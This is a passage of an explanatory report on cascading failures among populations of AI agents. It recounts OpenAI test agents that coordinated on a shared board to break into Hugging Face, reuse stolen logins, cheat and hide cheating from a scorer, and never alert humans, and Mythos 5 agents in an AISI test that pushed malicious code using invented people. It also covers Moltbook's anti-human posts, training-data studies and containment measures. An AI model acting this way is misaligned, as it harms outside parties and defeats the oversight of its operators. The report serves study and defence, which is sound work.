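| To help peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail. The sorting also covers only agents that joined at the peak, so it cannot show why the earliest agents joined or why others stayed out.

The most common reason was that the agents had concluded, from the paper that describes the test, that a scorer would reject any answers they had obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. The agents could already produce the answers, so they could have submitted them and passed.

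Many agents stayed wrong for days because each agent shut down once it submitted its work and could not return to report that it had passed. The others kept relying on the same reading of the same paper. As in an information cascade, their agreement was little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion, and no contrary evidence reached them.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A third kept using a stolen login but refused to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. The agents also tried to conceal their cheating, mainly from the automated scorer.

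A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some decided it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few instead raised their concerns on the board, where they asked the group doing the damage what to do.

### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, with the attack at its height, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. This did not happen because someone had recognised the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they think some outside process killed the agents, because none had discussed running out of budget together.

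The agents were also losing interest, since the attack had turned up nothing useful about the scorer. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. One posted a note that its login no longer worked, and another decided to wait in case the service recovered.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off a new alert. Investigators followed it up and found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files on 20 July, 12 days after the new board appeared. OpenAI then stopped the tests and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

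### What the investigation leaves out

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim that training agents to work together taught them to improvise message boards. The claim is plausible, but outsiders have not tested it.

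The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check the collection, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found it in all but one case, so the record of the board is nearly complete. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for contact with the board, so they show very little about the tens of thousands of agents that never found it. Over 90% of the board's established members joined the attack, but this figure doesn't apply to all the agents that OpenAI launched.

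AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and in one case failed to mention that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The researchers could not rule out that the analysts had lied. The counts of agents and messages rest partly on simple text searches, so they are more reliable than the accounts of the agents' motives.

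The test also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for coding agents could cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. Even a reduction that large leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because one agent can start a board that hundreds of others then use.

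### Mythos 5 agents in a British test

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents from another company leaving messages for one another. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

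One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and reused them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent published the login to its own GitHub account so that other agents could use it.

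In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. Some agents used what others had left behind, and AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort. The nine cases were therefore not independent, and the 21% rate is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would misbehave on its own.

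The conditions resembled OpenAI's in some ways. Both companies' safety filters against hacking were off, the challenge was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

The agents may not have believed that their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An agent's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore a weak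 excuse, and a monitor that accepts such reasoning could miss a real attack.

### How well each view explains July

The accident view works best as an explanation of how the group formed. Broken tasks, a store that every agent shared and very large budgets combined in a way that nobody at OpenAI had foreseen. Working tasks or separate stores would probably have prevented this particular board. The view explains less well what came next, because in its strict form every part does its job properly, whereas these agents were cheating and often knew it. They also recruited other agents and left notes for their successors, which failing power lines do not do.

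Those facts suggest a group with an aim of its own, as does the obedience of agents that risked their runs because of requests on the board. But, as Anderson points out, agents mostly found the group because they were already trying to cheat. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned helping peers, while 97 wanted to know about the scorer. When the coordinators stopped running, the remaining agents made no known attempt to keep the group going for its own sake. The attack therefore supports Cotra's forecast of a rogue deployment more with evidence that agents can organise than with evidence that they want to persist.

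Sceptics can point to the missing safeguards and to the days the group spent trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with their view, because staff noticed parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the tests still went on or resumed. AISI's staff, however, shut everything down within an hour of noticing, which suggests that people can contain such a group quickly once they recognise what is happening.

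## Machine revolts in fiction, and calls to revolt among real agents

Writers imagined artificial populations turning on people long before anyone could build one. Their stories may describe what such populations do, or they may lead people to watch for the wrong signs. The stories may also help cause the behaviour, because language models learn from text that includes them.

### How revolts spread in fiction

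In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. Butler proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, except that people do the selecting by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best. He predicted that people would depend on machines more and more, until they were to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed most of its machines to prevent this. In both works, the danger comes from the combined effect of many owners each making a sensible choice to buy a better machine, and the machines don't have to plot against people.

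Robots revolt openly in Karel Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923. A company sells artificial workers, called robots, by the thousand, and governments use them as soldiers. Helena, the manager's wife, hopes that robots will not hate people if they are more like humans, so she asks Gall, one of the company's scientists, to change them. He secretly makes a few hundred robots more irritable. About three years later, a group of robots in Le Havre appeals to robots everywhere. The robots seize weapons, railways, ships and radio stations, and distribute leaflets ordering every robot to kill all humans and then return to work.

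The managers disagree about the cause. Gall blames the change to the robots. Busman, who keeps the accounts, answers that only one robot in a million has it. He blames the number of robots, which grew because customers kept ordering more. Both could be right under Granovetter's model of riots, in which a few instigators can set off a crowd only if enough others will follow. It is less clear why ordinary robots, which supposedly have no desires, would follow. Perhaps they obey the leaflet as they would any other order. The revolt would then spread much like the harmful instructions that researchers have passed between AI agents.

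The managers also rely on a poor warning sign, the mail boat's timetable. When the boat arrives exactly on time, they celebrate because they take this as proof that people are still in charge, but the robots have taken over and also keep to the timetable.

Before they discover this, the managers plan to build a factory in every country. The new robots would differ in colour and language, and the managers would stir up hatred between them so that they could never unite. A call to revolt would spread less easily among robots that speak different languages. Different designs might also prevent one fault from affecting every robot, as a mix of models can among AI agents. But the hatred would create a new danger, since many of these robots would be soldiers.

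Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) imagines machines that turn against each other without any such plan. During a war with the Soviet Union, automatic underground factories on the American side build "claws", small machines that hunt living things. The factories also redesign the claws, making one type that looks like a wounded soldier and another that looks like a boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers take one in out of pity, and it lets in the rest. Nobody has urged the machines to rebel, and they are still doing the job people gave them, but the badges that once protected American troops no longer work. By the end, one type carries a bomb that a factory designed to destroy the other types. Their conflict does not save the humans, because a machine of that type has already tricked the main character into revealing how to reach the last refuge, on the Moon.

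In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), the crew of a spaceship find a planet dominated by swarms of tiny metal "flies". One of the crew suggests that the flies descend from machines that arrived on another civilisation's ship millions of years earlier. Hayles explains in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* why small machines won out over large ones. The machines evolved to run on sunlight, and a smaller machine needs less of it. If one large machine uses as much power as 1,000 small ones, the same patch of sunlight can support either, but one accident could destroy the large machine and leave 999 of the small ones.

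Together, the flies can produce electromagnetic fields that leave crew members as helpless as infants. *The Possibility of Community?*, a study of the novel, attributes their effectiveness to a hive instinct instead of a central intelligence. Hayles compares them to a school of fish, in which each fish responds only to its nearest neighbours. Anderson expects selection to favour persistent groups of AI agents too, but Lem's machines had millions of years to evolve and could build their own successors.

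"The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film in *The Animatrix* (2003), tells how the world of *The Matrix* came about. A household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner and pleads self-defence, telling the court that it did not want to die. It loses the case, and robots and human sympathisers protest across the industrialised world. Governments fear a rebellion and destroy millions of robots. The survivors set up their own country, whose economy soon outgrows those of the human nations. These nations respond with a blockade and then nuclear weapons, and the robots go to war.

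The trial is public, so many robots can react to it at once, and the unrest does not have to pass from one robot to the next. Much of what follows is a feedback loop between robots and people. The governments' fear of a rebellion helps cause one, and each side's attempt to protect itself gives the other a stronger reason to fight.

### Slaves, workers and intent

Many of these plots draw on the history of slave and worker revolts. The Czech word *robota* means drudgery or servitude, and a *robotnik* is a peasant or serf, according to *RUR*, an online guide to Capek's play. In the English version, which the translator changed considerably according to the guide, the leaflet addresses "Robots throughout the world", much as communists called on the workers of the world, and the manager asks who taught the robots these phrases. The prosecutor in "The Second Renaissance" quotes from the Dred Scott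 case of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens.

Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the long history of slave revolts. Dihal's argument is partly moral. Throughout history, people who gained a life of ease did so by leaving the work to an exploited class. If machines acquire minds, they might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. An article in The Conversation, also published by the World Economic Forum (2018), explains that this leads to fear because many people presume that AI research is leading towards minds, and that minds will want to be free.

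That presumption is a poor guide to today's agents. Enslaved people had needs, families and plans that slavery denied them, so their wish for freedom needs no special explanation. A language model gets its tendencies from training, so a wish to be free would also have to come from training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to get past a scorer, and rarely considered people.

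Cave and Dihal, in an essay republished by Brewminate, call rebellion the most potent fear about AI. They note that writers have retold the story as technology changed, with HAL 9000 during the space race and Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Szollosy's *Why haven't our fears of robots changed in a hundred years?* makes a similar point about the familiar plot in which a greedy company and an overconfident scientist create a slave that stops obeying.

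The problem with this plot is that harm begins with a machine wanting something rather than with an accident. Someone who knows only such stories might watch for hatred or ambition and overlook two pricing programs that keep reacting to each other. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* goes further and treats even Busman's explanation, that people lost control through sheer numbers, as a disguised version of the evil robot myth. That seems too harsh, because the flash crash of 2010 shows that automated systems can do damage through numbers and momentum without malice.

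The criticism fits *R.U.R.* and "The Second Renaissance" better than it fits the other works. Butler, Dick and Lem all describe machines that can overwhelm people without resenting them.

### Moltbook's calls to revolt

Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Li reports that over 150,000 agents registered within three days. By 31 January, they were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day in more than 2,200 communities. Posts that could have come from Capek's robots soon appeared, some claiming consciousness and others declaring humanity obsolete. The founding post of the mock religion Crustafarianism announced that 63 seats for prophets were still open. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

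The number of agents is a poor measure of how many took part. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that Moltbook later claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its home page but only about 1.5 million posts, so at least a million agents had never written a post. When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were running them, an average of 88 each. Li's records of the first two weeks include 55,932 agents. *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems* (Myers, 2026) reports that Meta bought the site on 10 March.

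People could also post as any agent themselves, because the site had left its database unsecured. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, checked several of the most widely shared screenshots. Stewart traced some to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that did not exist on the site.

### Using timing to find the people

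Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at when agents posted. Moltbook's agents usually ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to write something. An agent that people leave alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals. One whose owner keeps telling it to post should be less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

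CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. One with gaps of half an hour, 1 hour, 14 hours and half an hour has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.44.

Li could classify 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Li counts 15.3% of them as autonomous because their CoV was below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because theirs was above 1. The other 29.9% were in between.

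Li then found the first post on each of six themes that had drawn attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after the site's 44-hour shutdown in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Share before | Share after | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9 |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2 |
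| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | – | – | 2.5 |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6 |

Li concludes that the themes behind the headlines came overwhelmingly from people. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

Hostility to humans was rare. Even at its peak of 0.43%, it would account for about 185 of the 43,000 posts on a busy day. Some of it was also not very sincere. Li found 118 identical posts that combined the slogan "AI Agents United - No more humans" with an offer to trade upvotes, all from accounts with very irregular timing.

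### How far to trust the timing

The shutdown was Li's main check on the method. When the site came back, it had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected the first to reconnect to be owners who were actively prompting their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

However, Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart. Li attributes this to scheduled agents, which needed no reconnection and came back before people did, but that contradicts the first explanation. The 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with Li's figure of 54.8% for the full two weeks. The other checks do not help much, because neither what the agents wrote nor who owned them was significantly related to their timing.

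Agents that people leave alone can also be irregular, because they don't have to post every time they wake. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time. Its CoV is then

√(1 − p),

which is 0.71 if it posts half the time and 0.87 if it posts a quarter of the time. Since this never exceeds 1, random skipping alone cannot explain the agents that Li counts as human-influenced. An agent that posts in bursts when a topic comes up could still go above 1.

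The first account to publish an anti-human post had a CoV of 0.88. An agent that nobody prompted would have the same CoV if it posted at random about 22% of the times it woke, so the timing doesn't show that a person was behind the post. Li relies instead on the steep fall in anti-human posts after the restart. But talk of "my human", which Li does not attribute to people prompting their agents, also fell almost fourfold, so the anti-human posts may have declined because they were no longer novel.

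An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be expressing its owner's ideas. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write contempt for humanity into such a file once, and the agent might then post about it on schedule for weeks.

Myers, who reviewed 35 papers on Moltbook, notes that the 54.8% figure comes from a single study, which the others cite without replicating it. It would be safer to say that people were involved in much of the site's most striking content than to give a percentage.

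### Other ways to separate people from agents

*Form Without Function* (2026) examines what changed when the site altered its instructions to agents. The amount of posting, commenting, voting and spam changed with the instructions, but the flattering tone, similar vocabulary and similar identities stayed the same, so the paper attributes them to the underlying models. Li's split between people and autonomous agents leaves out this possibility. If many agents start to write about their own consciousness, the cause may be a tendency of the model they share, rather than their owners or anything they have read from one another.

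Comparing agents with people would help identify such habits. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied claims about identity on Moltbook, and lists the lack of a similar sample from a human forum as its most important gap. People on Reddit also write about machine consciousness when it is in the news. The researchers did not confirm that all the accounts were agents, although one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. Li and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that Moltbook had no human users in the loop.

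The calls to revolt, whoever wrote them, could be dangerous only if other agents took them up, and there is little sign that they did. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. Replies also rarely continued the anti-human theme. About 97% of the anti-human content was in opening posts, although these made up only a third of everything written on the site.

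The characteristics of a thread's opening post also faded quickly in the replies. In threads that people had probably started, they faded with a half-life of 0.58 levels of reply, which leaves about 30% after one reply and 9% after two. In threads that autonomous agents had started, the half-life was 0.72 levels, which leaves about 38% and 15%. These figures come from only 267 threads, because few conversations were deep enough.

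*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) allows for two readings of such results. The agents may have produced only a thin imitation of social life, or their social behaviour may be very different from ours. The July attack makes the second reading harder to dismiss, because those agents organised themselves through terse notes that would have confused an outsider. But those notes led to coordinated action, whereas the studies of Moltbook mostly measure talk. An agent that read a call to revolt and then began refusing its owner's instructions would be better evidence of a revolt.

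### The robot that led the others away

In November 2024, a video that appeared to show a robot revolt in a Shanghai showroom spread on Chinese social media. In the video, a small robot called Erbai approaches some larger robots at night and asks whether they are working overtime. One replies that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai invites it home, and a dozen robots follow.

Feng's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* identifies Erbai's maker as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, a Chinese start-up. According to Deccan Herald, the maker said it had staged the scene as a test and had commanded the robot to do it. The Shanghai company that owned the larger robots said Erbai had gained access to their internal controls, but *China’s AI robot “Er Bai” actually led a great escape* (2024), by King of Computer Media, reports that the two companies had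 arranged the access in advance. It adds that the robots never got out of the building because the main door was not connected to the network.

Some coverage left a more alarming impression. NDTV's *Pint-Sized Robot Kidnaps 12 Big Robots From Showroom In China* reported that the manufacturers had confirmed the video was authentic, and repeated a claim that a different company, Unitree Robotics, was involved. The video can be authentic without showing a revolt. The larger robots probably moved because Erbai had permission to control them and gave the command "go home", so the sad conversation beforehand may have had no effect. The video does show that whoever controls one robot may be able to move many others if that robot has permission to control them.

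### Do the stories teach models to misbehave?

Models are trained on text in which AIs deceive people and seize power. They might learn from it that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when told that they are AIs. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Fiction is only one possible source, since the training data also includes news reports and papers on AI safety.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI in the training data. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

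The researchers then gave the models over 4,000 situations, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. About two-thirds of the situations were similar to those in the invented documents. The rest tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

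| What the model read | Situations like those in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The results support the idea that training models on text about AI affects how they answer. Removing such text reduced bad choices, and adding good examples reduced them much more, even in new situations. The benefit lasted through further training of the kind that companies use to make models helpful and safe. After that training, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

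The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. After the further training, the model that had been given the bad examples made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though they also found that some ways of adding the examples caused a lasting increase in bad choices. A model choosing at random between two options would choose badly half the time, so a score of 51% shows that the model had little preference between good and bad actions.

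The experiment also cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing. The filter removed most text about AI, whether factual or fictional, and the invented documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction. The models only chose between written options and did not act with tools or alongside other agents.

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), found that a model which learned to cheat for reward could start to misbehave in other ways. Standard training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. When the researchers added documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had inferred what sort of character it was from what it had done.

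Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, has warned that the problem could get worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because text about such AIs is far more negative. The experiment by Tice and colleagues used small models, so it could not test this prediction.

If stories about machine revolts do shape a model's behaviour, every copy of the model will have learned from the same stories. An apparent spread of revolt among the copies could therefore be a correlated failure, in which they act alike because of their shared training rather than because they influence one another.

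Moltbook looked like a good place for agents to act out a machine revolt, because the site told them that they were among other AIs while humans watched, which is close to the opening of many such stories. Yet at most about one post in 200 was hostile to humans, and people may have prompted many of those. Safety training may have held the agents back, so this is only modest evidence against the hypothesis. The July attack, in which the text that misled agents most was a research paper, suggests that they can cooperate in doing harm without acting out such a story.

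A better experiment would train two models, one without fiction about AI and the other without factual writing about AI, and give both the same safety training. Researchers could then put a few hundred copies of each in a closed forum with real tasks and an occasional planted call to revolt. If the stories matter, copies of the model trained without them should follow these calls less often.

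## Which measures stop a cascade

People can keep one agent's misbehaviour from spreading to others, whatever caused it, by making agents harder to influence, cutting the links between them, slowing them down, making them less alike, or giving them rules for dealing with one another.

### Bringing R below 1

Suppose an affected agent writes to six others a day, a quarter of them take up a harmful instruction, and each stays affected for one day. The branching number R is then 6 × 0.25 × 1 = 1.5. R falls below 1 if any one of these three numbers drops by more than a third, to fewer than four contacts a day, an uptake below 16.7%, or less than 16 hours affected.

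| Change | R | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | A cascade that takes hold reaches 58% of agents |
| Five contacts a day instead of six | 1.25 | A cascade that takes hold reaches 37% |
| Contacts and uptake both 20% lower | 0.96 | One affected agent leads to 25 in total on average |
| Three contacts a day | 0.75 | One affected agent leads to 4 in total on average |

Two modest measures can therefore succeed together where each would fail alone.

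This arithmetic applies only to contagion. A measure that stops a contagion may have no effect on an overload or a correlated failure, or may make it worse.

### Making agents harder to affect

Warnings and filters make agents less likely to take up what other agents send them. The best evidence for these measures is a one-paragraph warning that stopped self-spreading text on one Claude model. If each affected agent would otherwise affect 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5), just over a third of the agents would need complete immunity to stop the cascade.

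Operators can also limit what an affected agent can do. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a principle of "least agency", under which agents get only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. An agent that can read email but not send it may accept a harmful instruction, but it can't email the instruction to anyone else.

These measures make agents less useful. In interviews with companies, Reid and colleagues found that agents dealing with customers usually have narrow jobs and strict limits, which leave them less able to solve unexpected problems. Filters also block some legitimate messages. If agents send 100,000 legitimate messages a day and a filter blocks 1% of them, 1,000 are lost.

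### Cutting links

Dividing a population into separate cells limits how far a cascade can go. Suppose a company splits 1,000 agents into 20 cells of 50. At R = 1.5, an instruction that takes hold in one cell reaches about 29 agents, compared with about 583 in the undivided population. If each affected agent has a 1% chance of passing the instruction to another cell, each outbreak causes about 0.3 such transfers on average, so the spread between cells soon dies out. At 10%, each outbreak causes about three, which could be enough to carry the instruction through the whole company.

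In the experiments with self-spreading ideas, few agents in a coding team adopted an idea when its first carrier could contact only one other agent, which offers some support for limiting contact between agents. The July attack shows how easily an operator can overlook a link between agents, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents shared.

Cutting links can backfire in other kinds of cascade. If agents respond to the share of their contacts that are active, removing inactive contacts increases the influence of each active one. When overload is the risk, disconnecting a busy agent sends its work to the others and may start the cascade the operator wanted to prevent.

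The main drawback of restricting how agents communicate is that they work together less well. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that agents need to communicate freely to handle many kinds of task, but that this freedom also allows secret collusion and coordinated attacks. Restricting agents to fixed message formats would make their messages easier to check, but would also prevent them from explaining anything the formats do not cover.

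### Slowing the system down

In the example with R = 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one agent affects an average of 387 agents within 12 days. If the operator freezes every agent for six of those days but leaves the harmful text in their memories, R is still 1.5 when they restart. A cascade that takes hold then reaches the same 58% of the population, six days later than it would have without the freeze.

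The delay helps if someone uses it. If engineers need 12 days to build a filter, the six-day freeze limits the outbreak to about 32 agents by the time the filter is ready. If they clean the agents' memories during the freeze, the outbreak ends. The five-second trading pause of 2010 worked because buyers returned while it lasted.

Limits on how fast agents act have a similar weakness. If a nightly reset clears the agents' memories, halving their daily messages halves R. But if each agent stays affected until it has sent six messages, sending them more slowly leaves R unchanged.

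Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through agents faster than people can intervene, so they favour automatic limits over step-by-step human approval. A person checking one action a minute can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 agents each take 100 actions a day, checking them all would take 209 people. An automatic stop is much cheaper, but it also halts useful work, which could be dangerous if the agents were balancing a power grid.

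### Making agents less alike

A mix of models can lower the average uptake. If half the agents in the example switch to a second model that is immune to the harmful instruction, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If the second model is instead 40% as susceptible as the first, R falls only to 1.05, and the cascade can still grow.

Variety among agents reduces how many fail at once in a correlated failure. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) adds that speed does more harm when all the agents react the same way. Varying the agents' rules may help more than varying their models, as it did in the simulation of AI-managed savings.

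Staggering agents' actions can keep them from overloading a shared service. If 10,000 agents retry a failed request in the same second, they can overwhelm a service that handles 200 requests a second. If each agent waits a random time of up to a minute before retrying, the service receives about 167 requests a second, and the average delay is 30 seconds. Adding a second model costs more than staggering because the company has to test and maintain it, and the second model may be worse at the job.

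### Giving agents rules and institutions

Rules that reduce what an agent gains by following others can raise the threshold at which it joins in. Enforcement seems to matter more than instructions. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which telling agents not to collude could fail when agents benefited from colluding, whereas outside enforcement reduced collusion.

Enforcers need to know which agent did what. Human institutions rely partly on the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, but Reid and colleagues note that neither deters an agent, whose identity may be temporary. They therefore treat identity systems and shared records as the basis for other controls.

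Markets could also charge agents for the burdens they place on others. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions for sharing out limited resources. In Anthropic's experiment with a crowded job queue, agents made 2.4 million requests in one run, which would have cost $24,000 at one cent each. An agent with a budget would have had a reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues also ask how separate an economy of agents should be from the human one. They expect the two to become closely connected by default, which would let trouble among agents reach people quickly.

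Institutions that wait for complaints could miss much of the harm. Baronchelli describes a market in which Anthropic's agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. Sellers with a stronger model earned more and buyers with one paid less, but people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 when the seller had the weaker model and $65 when the seller had the stronger one.

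Baronchelli would divide power among several institutions instead of giving it all to one. But he thinks it is more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

### What official and expert bodies advise

The Gradient Institute's August 2026 study for the Australian government, by Reid and colleagues, sorts measures by who can take them. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect or stop any of them. Companies that share a platform need common rules, because none controls the others' agents. On the open internet, a company depends on public infrastructure and collective action by people it may not know.

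The researchers separate controls that prevent a failure from those that limit its damage, and they want companies to check that both work. Such a check could have revealed before July that OpenAI's monitors were off. They also recommend practices from human organisations, such as never letting the same agent propose and approve an important action. They do not prescribe a set of controls, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost.

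In mid-2026, the companies consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, except when coding tools started helper agents to divide up a task. Much of the advice is therefore meant for systems that most companies have not built yet.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, included cascading failures in its top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. More than 100 industry experts contributed to the list. Tenable (2025), a security company, summarises the entry as describing a single error or false signal that spreads through linked agents and causes more damage as it goes.

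PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends isolating groups of agents and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. It also recommends access rights that expire when a task ends, which would shorten how long an affected agent can do harm, and circuit breakers between the agents that plan and those that act, which would automatically cut the connection when something goes wrong. PointGuard sells circuit breakers and expiring access rights, so its recommendation is weak evidence that they work.

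AI researchers are still looking for such evidence. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced up to $10 million for studies of large agent populations (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Google DeepMind acknowledged that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in group behaviour. The money is for realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, systems for identity and reputation, and ways to oversee agents already in use.

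The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* puts test environments first because other progress is hard to judge without them. It also calls for work on circuit breakers, limits on how fast agents act, and ways to stop them from acting in step. Security companies already sell some of these measures.

### Govern the environment, ban large swarms, or test first?

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, recommend investing as seriously in the environment agents share as in training individual models. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. The careful captains lose out, so fewer may turn back next time.

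A fine could change that. If a catch is worth 1,000 and inspectors detect one offender in five, a fine above 5,000 makes fishing near the whales unprofitable on average. This would work even on captains who don't care about whales, and a similar rule could restrain poorly trained agents. But somebody must have the power to inspect and fine those agents, and nobody has that power on the open internet.

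Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms. He argues that people must oversee agents and can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 among ten agents to 719,400 among 1,200.

Such a ban would be hard to define. A limit on team size would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July, because they were supposed to be working separately. A limit on how many agents a company may run at once would have covered them, but it would also ban thousands of harmless separate jobs. Davenport himself mentions a major benefit of large swarms: about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A ban might sacrifice less in ordinary work. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News reports that groups of more than about 25 agents start to lose efficiency because they have to divide up the work.

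Others would test whole populations of agents before release. Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers choose a risk, write down the rules of interaction that might produce it, and run a population under those rules. If the problem appears, they change the rules until it stops, then compare the results with how agents behave in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* calls for models that predict how such risks vary with a population's size, variety and network structure.

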